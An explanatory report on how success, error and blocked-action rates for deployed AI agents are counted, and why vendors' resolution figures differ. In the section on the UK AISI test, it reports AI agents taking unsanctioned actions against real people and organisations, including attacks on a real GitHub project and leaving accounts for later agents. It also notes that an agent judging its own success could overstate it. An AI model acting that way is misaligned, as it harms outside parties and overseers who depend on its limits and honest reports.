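# Reliability figures from deployed AI agents: how successes, errors, blocked actions and anomalies are counted, and why the counts are hard to compare

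## What a reliability figure for a deployed agent consists of

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that uses tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or issuing refunds. It is deployed once real customers or staff rely on it. Its operator is the organisation that runs it and holds its logs. Operators, and the companies that sell agents to them, publish figures from live use, such as the share of customer requests that the agent resolved, the share of its calls to other software that failed, and the number of actions that a safety check blocked. Whether these figures can be interpreted like the reliability figures that engineers give for a pump or a radio depends on what the operator counted and how.

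### One refund request and its log

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes to the shop's refund agent that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent asks for the order number and stops. The customer sends it, and the agent makes five requests to other software:

1. It looks up the order: $84 for the kettle, $10 for delivery.
2. It searches the shop's refund policy, and the search times out.
3. It searches again and gets the text.
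4. It asks the payment system for a refund of $94. The shop has put a check in front of the payment system, and the check blocks the request, because the agent has no authority to refund delivery charges.
5. It asks for $84. The check lets this through and the money moves.

The agent then writes a closing message. The customer does not reply.

Each of the five requests is a tool call, the smallest action that logs usually record. A turn is the agent's work from one human message until the agent next stops, so this exchange had two turns. A session is a connected series of turns, which in customer service means a conversation. A trace is the full record of a session's messages, tool calls and results.

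The check in front of the payment system is a gate, which an action has to pass before it runs. A person, a fixed rule or a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) may make the decision. Every action that goes to a gate is a gated action, whether it is allowed or blocked, so both refund requests qualify. The $94 request was also an out-of-scope attempt, because the agent tried to do something beyond what the operator had authorised. Such an attempt counts whether or not it succeeds.

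An operator could take quite different numbers from this one trace. One tool call in five returned an error, and the gate blocked one gated action out of two. A vendor that treats a silent customer as satisfied would also record a resolution, meaning a conversation it counts as solved by the agent (the definition varies by vendor). The customer is still $10 short and may not consider the problem solved.

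### Five choices behind every figure

Any reliability figure rests on five choices.

- The event is the thing that the operator counts. A timeout, a wrong refund and a complaint are different events, and one can happen without the others. Two kinds of event need their own names because people often mix them up. An anomaly is behaviour that someone or something has flagged as departing from a baseline or a rule, before anyone has confirmed that it matters. An incident is a confirmed event that meets a stated threshold of harm or severity.
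- The detector is whatever decides that an event occurred: an error code, a rule, a model acting as judge, a user or an auditor. Detectors make mistakes in both directions. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags, and the miss rate (or false negative rate) is the share of real cases that it fails to flag.
- The denominator is the quantity that the event count is divided by, such as tool calls or sessions.
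- The period is the stretch of time or use that the count covers.
- The population is the set of cases that went into the count. An operator may leave out test accounts, conversations that a human took over, or customers who gave up early.

To show how much these choices matter, this report uses an invented month of records from a refund agent like the one above, called the example log. Customers opened 10,000 conversations that month. The agent answered 9,000 of them and made 100,000 tool calls, about 11 per answered conversation. The numbers are round to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

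Suppose 100 of the tool calls in the log returned an error code, each in a different conversation, and the operator announces that its agent is "99.9% error-free". The same month's data would support at least three headline figures.

| What counts as an error | Errors | Divided by | Error-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool call that returned an error code | 100 | 100,000 tool calls | 99.9% |
| An answered conversation with at least one such call | 100 | 9,000 answered conversations | 98.9% |
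| The same, plus every conversation that the agent never answered | 1,100 | 10,000 opened conversations | 89.0% |

The agent did the same things in all three rows. The last row counts unanswered chats against the agent. The agent cannot fail in a conversation it never joined, but a customer who opened a chat and got no answer would hardly call the service error-free. An operator therefore has to decide whether the figure describes the agent or the service.

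The figures in the table also depend on how errors are detected. The payment system returns an error code when it rejects a request, but not when the agent refunds the wrong customer, because it processes that refund normally. An auditor who read the traces would find the mistaken refund, and the 99.9% would fall. The figures depend on the period as well. The month might be unusually quiet, or it might end the day before the operator switched to a new model.

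### The engineering definition

Engineers settled long ago what a reliability statement has to include. Lyu's *Software Reliability Theory* (2002) gives the standard definition of software reliability, which is the probability that software runs without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. In *RELIABILITY*, a short NASA note, Adams considers a statement complete only when it gives the probability, the intended function, the time and the conditions. His example is an aircraft navigation unit with a 0.9991 probability of operating as a named document requires for the next 10 hours in flight. He is still unsatisfied with this statement because it lacks a confidence interval.

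When an agent is called "error-free", there is usually no named document that defines an error and no stated period, such as 10 hours. The period is easy to supply and need not be clock time. *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* (Williams, 2014) reproduces course slides by software engineer John D. Musa in which the period can be measured in "natural units" such as transactions, telephone calls and API calls (requests from one program to another). Tool calls and conversations fit that list well.

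A reliability figure that doesn't specify a time period can hide differences between products with the same average lifetime. Adams compares two products that both last 100 hours on average. The first fails at a constant rate, while the second's lifetimes follow a bell curve around that average, with a standard deviation of 40 hours. The chance of lasting the first 10 hours is 0.905 for the first product and 0.988 for the second.

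Reliability in the engineering sense is also a probability about future operation, whereas a live figure counts what has already happened. Deriving the probability from the count requires an argument that next month will resemble last month. That argument is hard to make for an agent because of two terms in the definition of reliability, "failure" and "environment".

By Lyu's definition, a failure occurs when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. A refund agent has at least two parties who could count as the user. The customer who expected $94 perceives a failure, while the shop perceives a correct result because its policy excludes delivery charges. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists further decisions for a multi-turn task, including where it begins and ends and how to treat cases that the agent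 passes to a human, that the customer abandons or that hit a turn limit. Some outcomes are also matters of degree, such as the tone of an email. Zhao separates the failure itself from the procedure that judges it, which software testers call an oracle and which is the detector in the list above. The oracle may miss real failures or count acceptable results as failures.

Judging whether an agent succeeded is hard even in a laboratory. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models partly on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which agents issue refunds and change bookings. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so they used only the other 26. Accuracy on those tasks was significantly higher for all the agents. Operators have no answer key for live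 conversations, so they should expect to misjudge some of them too.

The environment is the other difficulty. Software engineers describe it with an operational profile: the kinds of request that arrive and how often each one does. The overall chance of failure on the next request is then a weighted sum,

P(failure) = Σ p(x) · f(x),

where p(x) is the share of requests of kind x and f(x) is the chance that the system fails on that kind. Zhao writes this sum for a program that always responds to a given input in the same way, so that f(x) is either 0 or 1. An agent may handle the same request well on Monday and badly on Tuesday, so f(x) lies somewhere between.

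Suppose the refund agent mishandles 1% of plain refunds and 20% of refunds on orders that came in several parcels. If 5% of requests involve several parcels, it fails on 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95% of requests. If a sale raises that share to 30%, it fails on 6.7%, even though the agent hasn't changed. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that the reliability of the same software can vary greatly with how it is used.

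A list of known faults is a poor guide to how often a system fails. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced, on average, about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth of the 0.2 prevented by fixing a single fault that surfaces every five years.

An agent's environment also includes an unusually large number of things. Rabanser and colleagues point out that databases migrate, interfaces change format and tool libraries get updates while the agent is in service. They also found that some models are sensitive to rewording, so an agent may handle "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" differently. An operator can hardly specify every phrasing that customers will use, but it can record which model version, tools and permissions were in place. Without that record,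 the environment behind a reliability figure is unspecified.

### Live figures and benchmark scores

A benchmark avoids much of this because its designers choose the tasks, decide what counts as success and reset the environment before each run. These controls also allow repeated testing under fixed conditions. But the tasks may be nothing like the operator's own traffic. Zhao distinguishes benchmark scores from claims about operational reliability, and argues that a score supports such a claim only when someone can justify the link between the test tasks and actual use.

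Live figures come from real requests, but nobody chose those requests, and most have no correct answer to check against. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, held three practitioner workshops in 2025 on the challenges of monitoring AI systems after deployment. NIST considers such monitoring crucial because these systems vary and behave unpredictably.

### What teams report, and what they do not let agents do

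*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account so far of how operators handle all this. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in full production and 6 in final pilots, and ran an online survey of people who build agents. The survey drew 306 valid responses, and they kept the 86 about systems in production or pilot use.

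The study's main finding is that reliability is the top challenge in development, but the survey evidence for this is limited. Only 29 respondents ranked the challenges, and 11 of them (37.9%) put "Core Technical Performance" first, a category that includes scalability, response time and computing resources as well as reliability and robustness. The interviews make the finding more believable. Seven of the 20 teams relied on expert review because their tests did not yet cover enough of the task, and five described correctness failures that grew as tasks became more complex.

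Pan and colleagues found that these agents reach production mostly because teams restrict them. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most 10 steps before a human intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of those agents diagnoses faults in live computer systems and proposes a plan, which human engineers then carry out. Three other teams kept the agent in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the real system.

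The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The models that interviewees named, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, are well behind those of late 2026, so the step limits may have loosened since. Pan and colleagues advise against reading their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Restricting agents matters for live figures even if the exact share is wrong.

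A low failure count may reflect the limits placed on an agent as much as the agent itself. An agent with read-only access to the payment system will issue no wrong refunds, however poor its judgement. In the kettle conversation, the agent requested the wrong amount, but the gate stopped the request, so a count of wrong refunds would still be zero. If the shop removed the gate, that count could rise even with the same model making the same requests.

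## Choosing the denominator: tool calls, turns, sessions or tasks

In the kettle conversation, the refund agent made one out-of-scope attempt when it asked for $94. The operator can report this as one attempt in five tool calls (20%), one in two turns (50%) or one in one session (100%). All three rates are correct, so an operator who publishes only one can choose the most flattering.

### What each unit suits and hides

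Tool calls are the easiest unit to count because the software usually records each one. They suit questions about the tools themselves, such as how often the payment system times out. But most calls in a long session are routine lookups, so almost any serious event looks rare when an operator divides the number of such events by the number of tool calls. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem with human oversight, in that checking every tool call may still miss the one consequential call among hundreds. Outsiders sometimes can't count calls at all. Six of the 30 agents surveyed in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) show a summary of their reasoning but no detailed record of their tool use.

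Turns suit questions about how people supervise an agent, because each turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or a person interrupts it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses turns to measure how often people interrupt Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users interrupt in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A rate per turn counts a ten-second turn as much as a forty-minute one. An agent that often stops to ask small questions also produces many short turns, which lowers its rate of errors per turn.

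Sessions are closer to what a customer experiences, but a session with one error counts the same as a session with ten, and long sessions have more chances to go wrong than short ones. Rates per session can also move in the opposite direction to rates per turn. Anthropic found that human interventions among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. The interruption figures cover different users, so the two findings don't conflict, but one user could produce both patterns. Someone who interrupts 5% of the turns in a 40-turn session interrupts twice. If the same person later interrupts 9% of the turns in 20-turn sessions, they average 1.8 interruptions per session.

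A task is a piece of work that someone wants done, and it is usually what the customer cares about. If the kettle customer returns the next day to argue about the missing $10, both sessions are part of one task. Another customer may ask for a refund and a change of address in the same session, which makes two tasks. Someone therefore has to decide where each task begins and ends, a decision that Zhao also lists for multi-turn work. In a test, each run is one attempt at a set task, but live operators' logs don't mark these boundaries. Some customer-service vendors also remove certain conversations before calculating their rates.

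For an event that only some actions can cause, a narrower denominator is often better than tool calls, turns, sessions or tasks. Only a refund request can produce a wrong refund, so wrong refunds per refund request is a fairer measure of the agent's judgement than wrong refunds per tool call, which falls whenever the agent does more searches. Similarly, blocked actions make more sense as a share of the actions that needed approval from a person or a classifier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports an extreme case of a broad denominator lowering a rate. The company knew of three break-ins after scanning about 141,000 test transcripts and four after widening the search to about 481 million, so the rate per transcript fell more than 2,000-fold.

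### What counts as one action

Even "per tool call" isn't a single denominator, because operators can divide the same work into calls in different ways.

Retries are the simplest example. In the kettle conversation, the policy search timed out and the agent repeated it. Counting both searches gives one error in five calls, while merging them gives four actions and no errors, since the second search worked. If half of the 100 errors in the example log were timeouts that succeeded on the second try, merging them would cut the error rate from 0.1% to about 0.05%.

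The refund requests are harder to classify. The agent asked for $94, was blocked, and then asked for $84. If the operator treats the second request as a retry of the first, the conversation has three actions, and the count includes the successful refund but not the out-of-scope attempt. Operators can reasonably merge retries to measure whether the agent eventually completes a task, but doing so is a bad idea when they want to measure what it tried along the way.

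Tool calls are harder to count when the main agent starts other agents, called subagents, and gives them part of the work. If the refund agent hands a complicated order to a subagent, which makes 30 tool calls and reports back, the operator could count 1 call, 30 or 31. If the agent starts to delegate more, the per-call error rate could therefore change sharply with no change in how often anything fails. Subagents also affect time-based figures because, as Anthropic points out, they let more work happen at once, which makes turns shorter.

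A coding agent can also link several commands in one call, which might run tests, delete the old version of a program and upload the new one. An operator who counts calls records one action, while an auditor who separates the commands records three, and the deletion may be the only one that matters. In customer service, a single call might refund 40 customers the wrong amount. The agent made one mistake, but the shop has 40 incorrect refunds to account for, so the error count could be either one or 40.

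Operators can make per-call rates easier to compare by writing down how they count retries, subagents and linked commands. Without a written rule, nobody can tell whether two rates have the same denominator.

### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

Anthropic used tool calls as the unit of analysis for much of its February 2026 study because other companies' requests arrive separately through its public API, and it has no reliable way to join them into sessions. It drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and had Claude classify each one in context, including the instructions and conversation history behind it.

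Claude judged about 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. It judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. Anthropic finds these numbers reassuring but warns that such averages can obscure riskier deployments. The numbers also may not apply to agents in general.

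Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, although they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. In those checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement. It sometimes found involvement where there was none, for example when the agent was moderating a message that a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound, and expects that no more than 80% of calls have direct human oversight. The estimates could also be too low, since a customer may review the agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't observe.

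Claude also couldn't distinguish real use from tests. The company couldn't know whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were tests. So an unknown number of calls in the sample could not have harmed anyone, probably including some of the most alarming ones.

The sampling method matters at least as much, because a random sample of calls contains more from agents that make many calls, such as coding agents, which edit files repeatedly. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the sampled calls. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* correctly reports this as a share of tool calls, but its headline makes a claim about where agents exist. If a coding session took 100 calls and every other kind took 10, an even split of calls would mean that only one session in eleven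 was about code.

This overrepresentation probably lowers the 0.8% figure, because most file edits are easy to undo. A refund agent that makes 11 reversible calls and then emails the customer does something irreversible in every conversation, but only one in twelve of its calls is irreversible. The overrepresentation may also lower the 73% figure for human involvement. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Complex tasks presumably take more calls, so an average over tasks would give simple tasks more weight and could well come out above 73%.

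### Typical turns and the longest turns

Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the company could follow its sessions from start to finish. It timed each turn from when Claude started working until it stopped. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat.

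The median Claude Code turn lasts less than a minute and has changed little, but turns at the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled in length in about three months. Anthropic leads with the longer turns, on the grounds that they come from the most ambitious uses, and states the percentile. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do* says Claude Code is working autonomously for longer than before, "now at over 45 minutes compared with under 25 minutes", in a sentence that omits the percentile. A reader would naturally take 45 minutes as the length of a typical turn, which is about a sixtieth as long.

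The unit matters as well as the percentile. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, reports the length of Claude Code sessions, using proprietary data from a different set of users. The median session lasted one minute, the 99th percentile was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94 minutes. A session can contain many turns with a human message between them, so the 94-minute figure doesn't show that these users let the agent run alone for twice as long as Anthropic's users did.

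For reliability, the median better reflects what most users experience. Long turns deserve separate attention because an agent that works alone for 45 minutes can take many actions before anyone checks its work.

### From a rate per call to a share of sessions

Suppose an operator publishes only an error rate per tool call, and a buyer wants to know how many sessions will contain an error. Let p be the chance of an error on one call and n the number of calls in a session. The chance that one call goes well is 1 − p. If every call has the same chance of error and the calls are independent, meaning that an error on one makes an error on another neither more nor less likely, then the chance that all n go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The share of sessions with at least one error is what remains:

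P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.4% and n = 25, this gives 1 − 0.996^25, so an agent whose tool calls are 99.6% error-free would have at least one error in 9.5% of sessions. At the same rate, the share rises to 33% for sessions of 100 calls and 87% for sessions of 500. An agent that takes on longer work will therefore have errors in a larger share of its sessions, even if its error rate per call stays the same.

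In the example log, the error rate is 0.1% per call and answered conversations average about 11 calls, so the formula predicts errors in 1.1% of conversations. The actual figure is also 1.1% (100 in 9,000), but the two match only because each of the 100 errors fell in a different conversation.

### When events cluster

Errors often come in groups. An agent may repeatedly call a tool that is down, or misread a request at the start and build every later step on the misreading. The calls are then not independent, and the formula gives the wrong answer. For example, 10,000 sessions of 25 calls each, with an error rate of 0.4% per call, produce 1,000 errors in 250,000 calls. Those errors could be spread across many sessions or concentrated in a few.

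| How the 1,000 errors fall | Sessions with an error | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| One in each affected session | 1,000 | 10% |
| Independently of one another | about 950 | 9.5% |
| Ten in each affected session | 100 | 1% |
| On every call in each affected session | 40 | 0.4% |

The per-call rate is the same in every row. When all sessions have n calls, the share with at least one error can be anywhere from p to n × p, and the formula gives a value near the top of that range when p is small and sessions are short. A buyer who applies it to clustered errors will overestimate how many customers are affected and underestimate how badly each of them is affected. Forty sessions in which every call fails need a different fix from 1,000 sessions with one error each.

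An operator that can link calls to sessions can count the affected sessions directly and doesn't need the formula. Anthropic couldn't link them for its API sample, in which 0.8% of actions were irreversible. If the agents in that sample made 25 calls per session, anywhere from 0.8% to 20% of sessions could have contained an irreversible action.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Unsanctioned actions were also clustered in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour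 is in other settings.

AISI reports the number of runs and actions for the two models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
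| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

Mythos 5 accounts for 89% of the problematic actions, but that figure is hard to interpret without the number of runs, because Mythos 5 had more runs than GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of runs with at least one such action corrects for this, and the gap is still large, at 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, this share counts a run with one minor action the same as a run with a long series of serious ones, and the count of actions doesn't include severity either.

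The 17 actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs, whereas a random distribution would have spread them across about 14 runs on average. AISI says that the 19 cases "clustered into a few connected behaviours" rather than being separate incidents, and came mostly from one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5. So the headline figure for the same events could be 19 actions, 10 runs or a handful of behaviours.

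Counting by run doesn't make the observations fully independent either. AISI found that one agent had left behind accounts and instructions that later agents discovered and used, so an action in one run could make an action in another more likely. Conditions also differed between runs. AISI had misconfigured the task prompt in some of them, and agents in those runs wrongly believed that no solution existed within the permitted scope.

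A later analysis gave a much higher figure for the same model. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic replayed the test from a particular point in a transcript, and that Mythos 5 began the main attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% is a share of replays from a point the investigators chose, whereas the 21% is a share of whole runs, many of which may never have reached a comparable point. The 83% therefore measures how readily the model attacks from that point, and can't be used to estimate how often a fresh run will end in an attack.

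## Counting successes

The kettle customer received $84, said nothing more and left. An operator could use any of four methods to test whether that conversation was a success. The methods differ in cost and in the errors they tend to produce.

- The user confirms that the problem is solved. This costs only a question, but many satisfied customers never answer it, so the count is usually too low. It can also be too high, because someone may write "thanks" before finding out that the money never arrived.
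- The user does not object. Software can apply this test to every conversation at almost no cost. Its typical error is to count people who gave up as satisfied.
- A model judges the trace. This costs an extra model call per conversation, and the judge can sometimes tell a customer who got help from one who lost patience. But it sees only the trace, so it can't know that a bank later rejected the refund.
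- Someone checks the result in the world, for example by looking up whether the right amount reached the right account. This is usually the most accurate test and the most expensive, so operators tend to apply it to a sample. A check of the end result can still miss a rule that the agent broke on the way.

In the example log, the agent answered 9,000 of the 10,000 opened conversations. Customers confirmed a solution in 3,000 of these and left silently in 3,600. The agent handed 1,500 to staff, and in the remaining 900 the customer complained. Suppose an auditor checks 200 of the silent cases and finds that the agent solved 150. If the same 75% holds for all 3,600, the agent solved about 2,700.

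| Test of success | Successes | Share of answered | Share of opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer confirmed | 3,000 | 33% | 30% |
| The customer confirmed or left silently | 6,600 | 73% | 66% |
| The customer confirmed, or the audit suggests a solution | about 5,700 | about 63% | about 57% |

The last row assumes that every confirmation was genuine and that the agent solved nothing in the conversations with a handover or a complaint. Among answered conversations, the rate varies by 40 percentage points depending on the test. Almost all published definitions differ mainly in how they treat silence.

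### How Fin counts a resolution

The software company Intercom defines two kinds of resolution in its pricing terms for Fin, its customer-service agent. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves without asking for more help, and 24 hours without a reply is enough to qualify. Both count equally towards the resolution rate, and Intercom charges $0.99 for either.

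A reply to a greeting isn't an answer, so it can't produce a resolution, and neither can a clarifying question that the customer ignores. If the kettle customer had left when asked for the order number, Fin would have recorded the conversation as abandoned. If a frustrated customer leaves after an answer, the conversation counts as a resolution unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person.

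Intercom deducts a resolution if the customer later reopens the same conversation, even in another billing period. That rule doesn't cover a customer who gives up on the chat and telephones the shop. In August 2026, a member of Intercom's user forum asked how other teams measure this (*Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*). Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* describes a partial measure, the recontact rate, which is the share of conversations whose customer had another conversation resolved in the previous 24, 48 or 72 hours. Because the rate also includes customers with an unrelated question and is divided by all conversations, an operator can't use it directly as the share of resolutions that failed.

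Fin also reports a looser measure, the deflection rate, which also counts customers who left before getting an answer or after reacting badly to one. If all 900 complainers in the example log left without reaching a person, the deflection rate would be 83% of answered conversations. A buyer comparing one product's deflection rate with another's resolution rate could therefore see 83% and 73% for identical behaviour.

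A resolution also stands if a staff member joins the conversation, provided that Fin had already answered and the customer hadn't asked for more help. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025), an Intercom customer, objected to this after reviewing four weeks of tickets. Fin had been involved in 40 of them, and Intercom's software had marked 16 (40%) as resolved. The customer judged that Fin had not solved 9 of those 16 and gave the real rate as 12.5%, but the remaining 7 out of 40 is 17.5%. This is an anecdote based on few tickets, judged by someone with a complaint. Intercom's reply in the thread is more informative, because it corrected what the company had told customers at an event, that a reply from staff would cancel the resolution.

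### The June 2026 change to Fin's rate

Fin's resolution rate used to be the number of resolved conversations divided by the number in which Fin was active. The denominator included what Intercom calls constrained conversations, in which Fin had no chance to answer. The operator might have told Fin to send that topic to staff, a preset workflow might have started first, Fin might have reached a usage limit, or the customer might have written only "Hi". Intercom removed these conversations from the denominator for new accounts from 25 June 2026 and for existing ones in early July.

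Intercom illustrates the change with an invented company that had 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin was active in 750, had a chance to answer in 500 and resolved 250.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement rate | 750 ÷ 1,000 = 75% | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% |
| Resolution rate | 250 ÷ 750 = 33% | 250 ÷ 500 = 50% |
| Automation rate (involvement × resolution) | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% |

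Intercom says that the resolution rate will rise while the automation rate, the number of resolutions and the bill stay the same. In the example log, if the agent was active in all 10,000 conversations and constrained in the 1,000 that it never answered, the same change would raise its resolution rate from 66% to 73%.

Intercom's main reason is that the old rate mixed two problems. An operator who saw 33% might have spent weeks improving Fin's answers when the cause was the operator's own rule, which sent a third of Fin's conversations to staff. The new reports show why Fin was constrained, so the operator can see which rules to change. It also seems fair not to count a question as an agent's failure if the agent wasn't allowed to answer it.

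But an operator can now raise the rate by keeping the agent away from topics it handles badly. Suppose that 100 of the 500 conversations in Intercom's illustration are about damaged parcels, and that Fin resolves only 10 of them. If the operator sends those 100 straight to staff, Fin resolves 240 of the remaining 400. Its resolution rate rises from 50% to 60%, although its automation rate falls from 25% to 24%. Under the old formula, the resolution rate would have fallen from 33% to 32%. Sending these conversations to staff may well be the right decision, but it doesn't make the agent better at answering questions.

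The automation rate is harder to inflate this way because its denominator is every conversation. But Fin's definition leaves out Custom Answers (preset replies and workflows), while the count of resolved conversations includes them. If an operator uses many Custom Answers, the involvement rate multiplied by the resolution rate won't exactly equal the automation rate.

The new definition can also make comparisons over time unreliable. Intercom's figures under it go back only to October 2025, and custom reports that operators built before the change still use the old formula. One company could therefore have two resolution rates for Fin in the same month, 33% and 50%.

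### Zendesk, Salesforce and Microsoft

Zendesk, a competitor of Intercom, had changed its own formula a month earlier. After 72 hours without a follow-up from the customer, a language model judges from the conversation whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk counts conversations judged resolved as verified resolutions and the rest as contained resolutions, meaning that the customer received an answer and asked for nothing more.

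Until 18 May 2026, only verified resolutions counted towards Zendesk's automated resolution rate. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) adds contained resolutions to the numerator and warns customers that their rate may rise. If Zendesk's model had agreed with the audit of the example log, it would have counted 5,700 of the 10,000 conversations as verified resolutions and another 900, which failed Zendesk's own check, as contained resolutions. The change would have raised the rate from 57% to 66%.

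Zendesk argues that operators need to see how much work the agent handles as well as how much it completes. Its dashboard shows the two kinds separately, but the combined rate doesn't distinguish them. Zendesk also reclassified up to two years of old conversations so that operators can follow a trend across the change in classification.

Waiting 72 hours doesn't always separate satisfied customers from those still waiting for help. In a comment under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, which describes an earlier version of the system, a customer reported that about 30% of 100 real tickets were not truly resolved, and pointed out that staff may need more than 72 hours to reply in a busy season. This is another anecdote, but slow replies could plausibly cause such miscounts.

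Salesforce, which runs its Agentforce agent on its own help site, defines a resolution as an interaction that ended without a handover to a person. It tracks customer-confirmed resolutions separately. After a year of use, it began to separate customers who ask for a person immediately from those the agent tried and failed to help. Fin excludes people who ask for a person before asking a question, whereas Salesforce still counts them as handovers.

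Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents, can count a session as resolved even if the user never confirms that the agent helped. According to Microsoft's guide to deflection, this happens when the agent asks "Did that answer your question?" and the user doesn't respond. If the user goes silent before that question, the session counts as abandoned after an hour. An operator could therefore raise its resolution rate by having the agent ask sooner. The guide measures the hour from the start of the session, but Microsoft's reference list of metrics requires 60 minutes of inactivity, which would give a long, active session more time to succeed.

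| Vendor | A silent customer | Waiting period | A customer who returns | A handover to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | Resolved, if Fin's last message was an answer | 24 hours | Deducted if the same conversation reopens | Not a resolution, though Intercom bills for handovers planned in a procedure |
| Zendesk | Contained, or verified if a model agrees | 72 hours | Not resolved if the customer follows up within 72 hours; no stated rule for later | Assisted escalation, not a resolution |
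| Salesforce | Resolved, if no handover took place | None stated | None stated | Escalation |
| Microsoft | Resolved after the closing question, otherwise abandoned | 60 minutes before a session counts as abandoned | A separate measure checks for contact within seven days | Escalation |

A recount by another vendor gives some idea of how much customers' silence affects the resolution rate in live data. In *The AI resolution rate gap*, Jovanović analyzed 29,003 conversations handled by Outlearn, which sells a competing agent. The agent closed 13,299 of them without a person (45.9%) and handed over 1,662 (5.7%). The remaining 14,042 (48.4%) fell into neither group. If every silent customer counted as satisfied, the resolution rate would be 94.3%.

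Outlearn has an interest in making its competitors' rates look inflated. Its 45.9% isn't a count of confirmed solutions either, because the agent decides when to close a conversation and could raise the rate by overstating its own success. 31% of the conversations came from one month. Jovanović concedes that public data can't show whether Outlearn's agent is worse than the others. The recount does show that nearly half of the conversations in one large set can be counted as successes instead of failures under a different rule for silence.

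### Averages and maximums

Advertised rates are also hard to compare because some describe a typical customer and others describe the best one. Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates* gives an average of 51% for Fin in the text. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives Fin an average of 56% within 30 days and a maximum of 90%. Both pairs are older than Fin's current figures, but in each the maximum is about 35 points above the average.

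An "up to" figure tends to rise as a vendor gains customers, even if the agent stays the same, because it becomes more likely that one customer receives almost entirely easy questions. The 86% and 51% figures may also have different denominators. Anthropic describes the 51% as a resolution rate and the 86% as a share of a customer's support volume, which sounds more like Fin's automation rate.

Averages can also change for reasons other than performance. Earlier in 2026, Intercom gave Fin's average resolution rate as 67%, when more than 7,000 teams used it. Fin's *Improve customer engagement with the #1 AI Agent* now gives 76% across 12,000 brands, counting only conversations in which Fin had the opportunity to answer. Intercom reports steady monthly gains, so Fin may well have improved. But the customer base has changed and the earlier figure presumably used the old definition, so a buyer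 can't tell how much of the nine-point rise came from better answers.

Even a single vendor may publish two different rates. Tableau, a Salesforce company, reports in one paragraph that Agentforce resolves more than 85% of support requests and that it had a resolution rate of nearly 80% over its first million. The higher figure could describe recent months and the lower one the whole period, but Tableau doesn't say so.

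### Payment per resolution

When a vendor charges per resolution, the definition of success also determines the bill. Intercom argues that this pricing aligned its incentives with its customers', because its revenue depended on Fin's performance. The argument has some merit, since a vendor that charges per message earns money even from a useless conversation, while Intercom earns nothing when the customer asks for a person.

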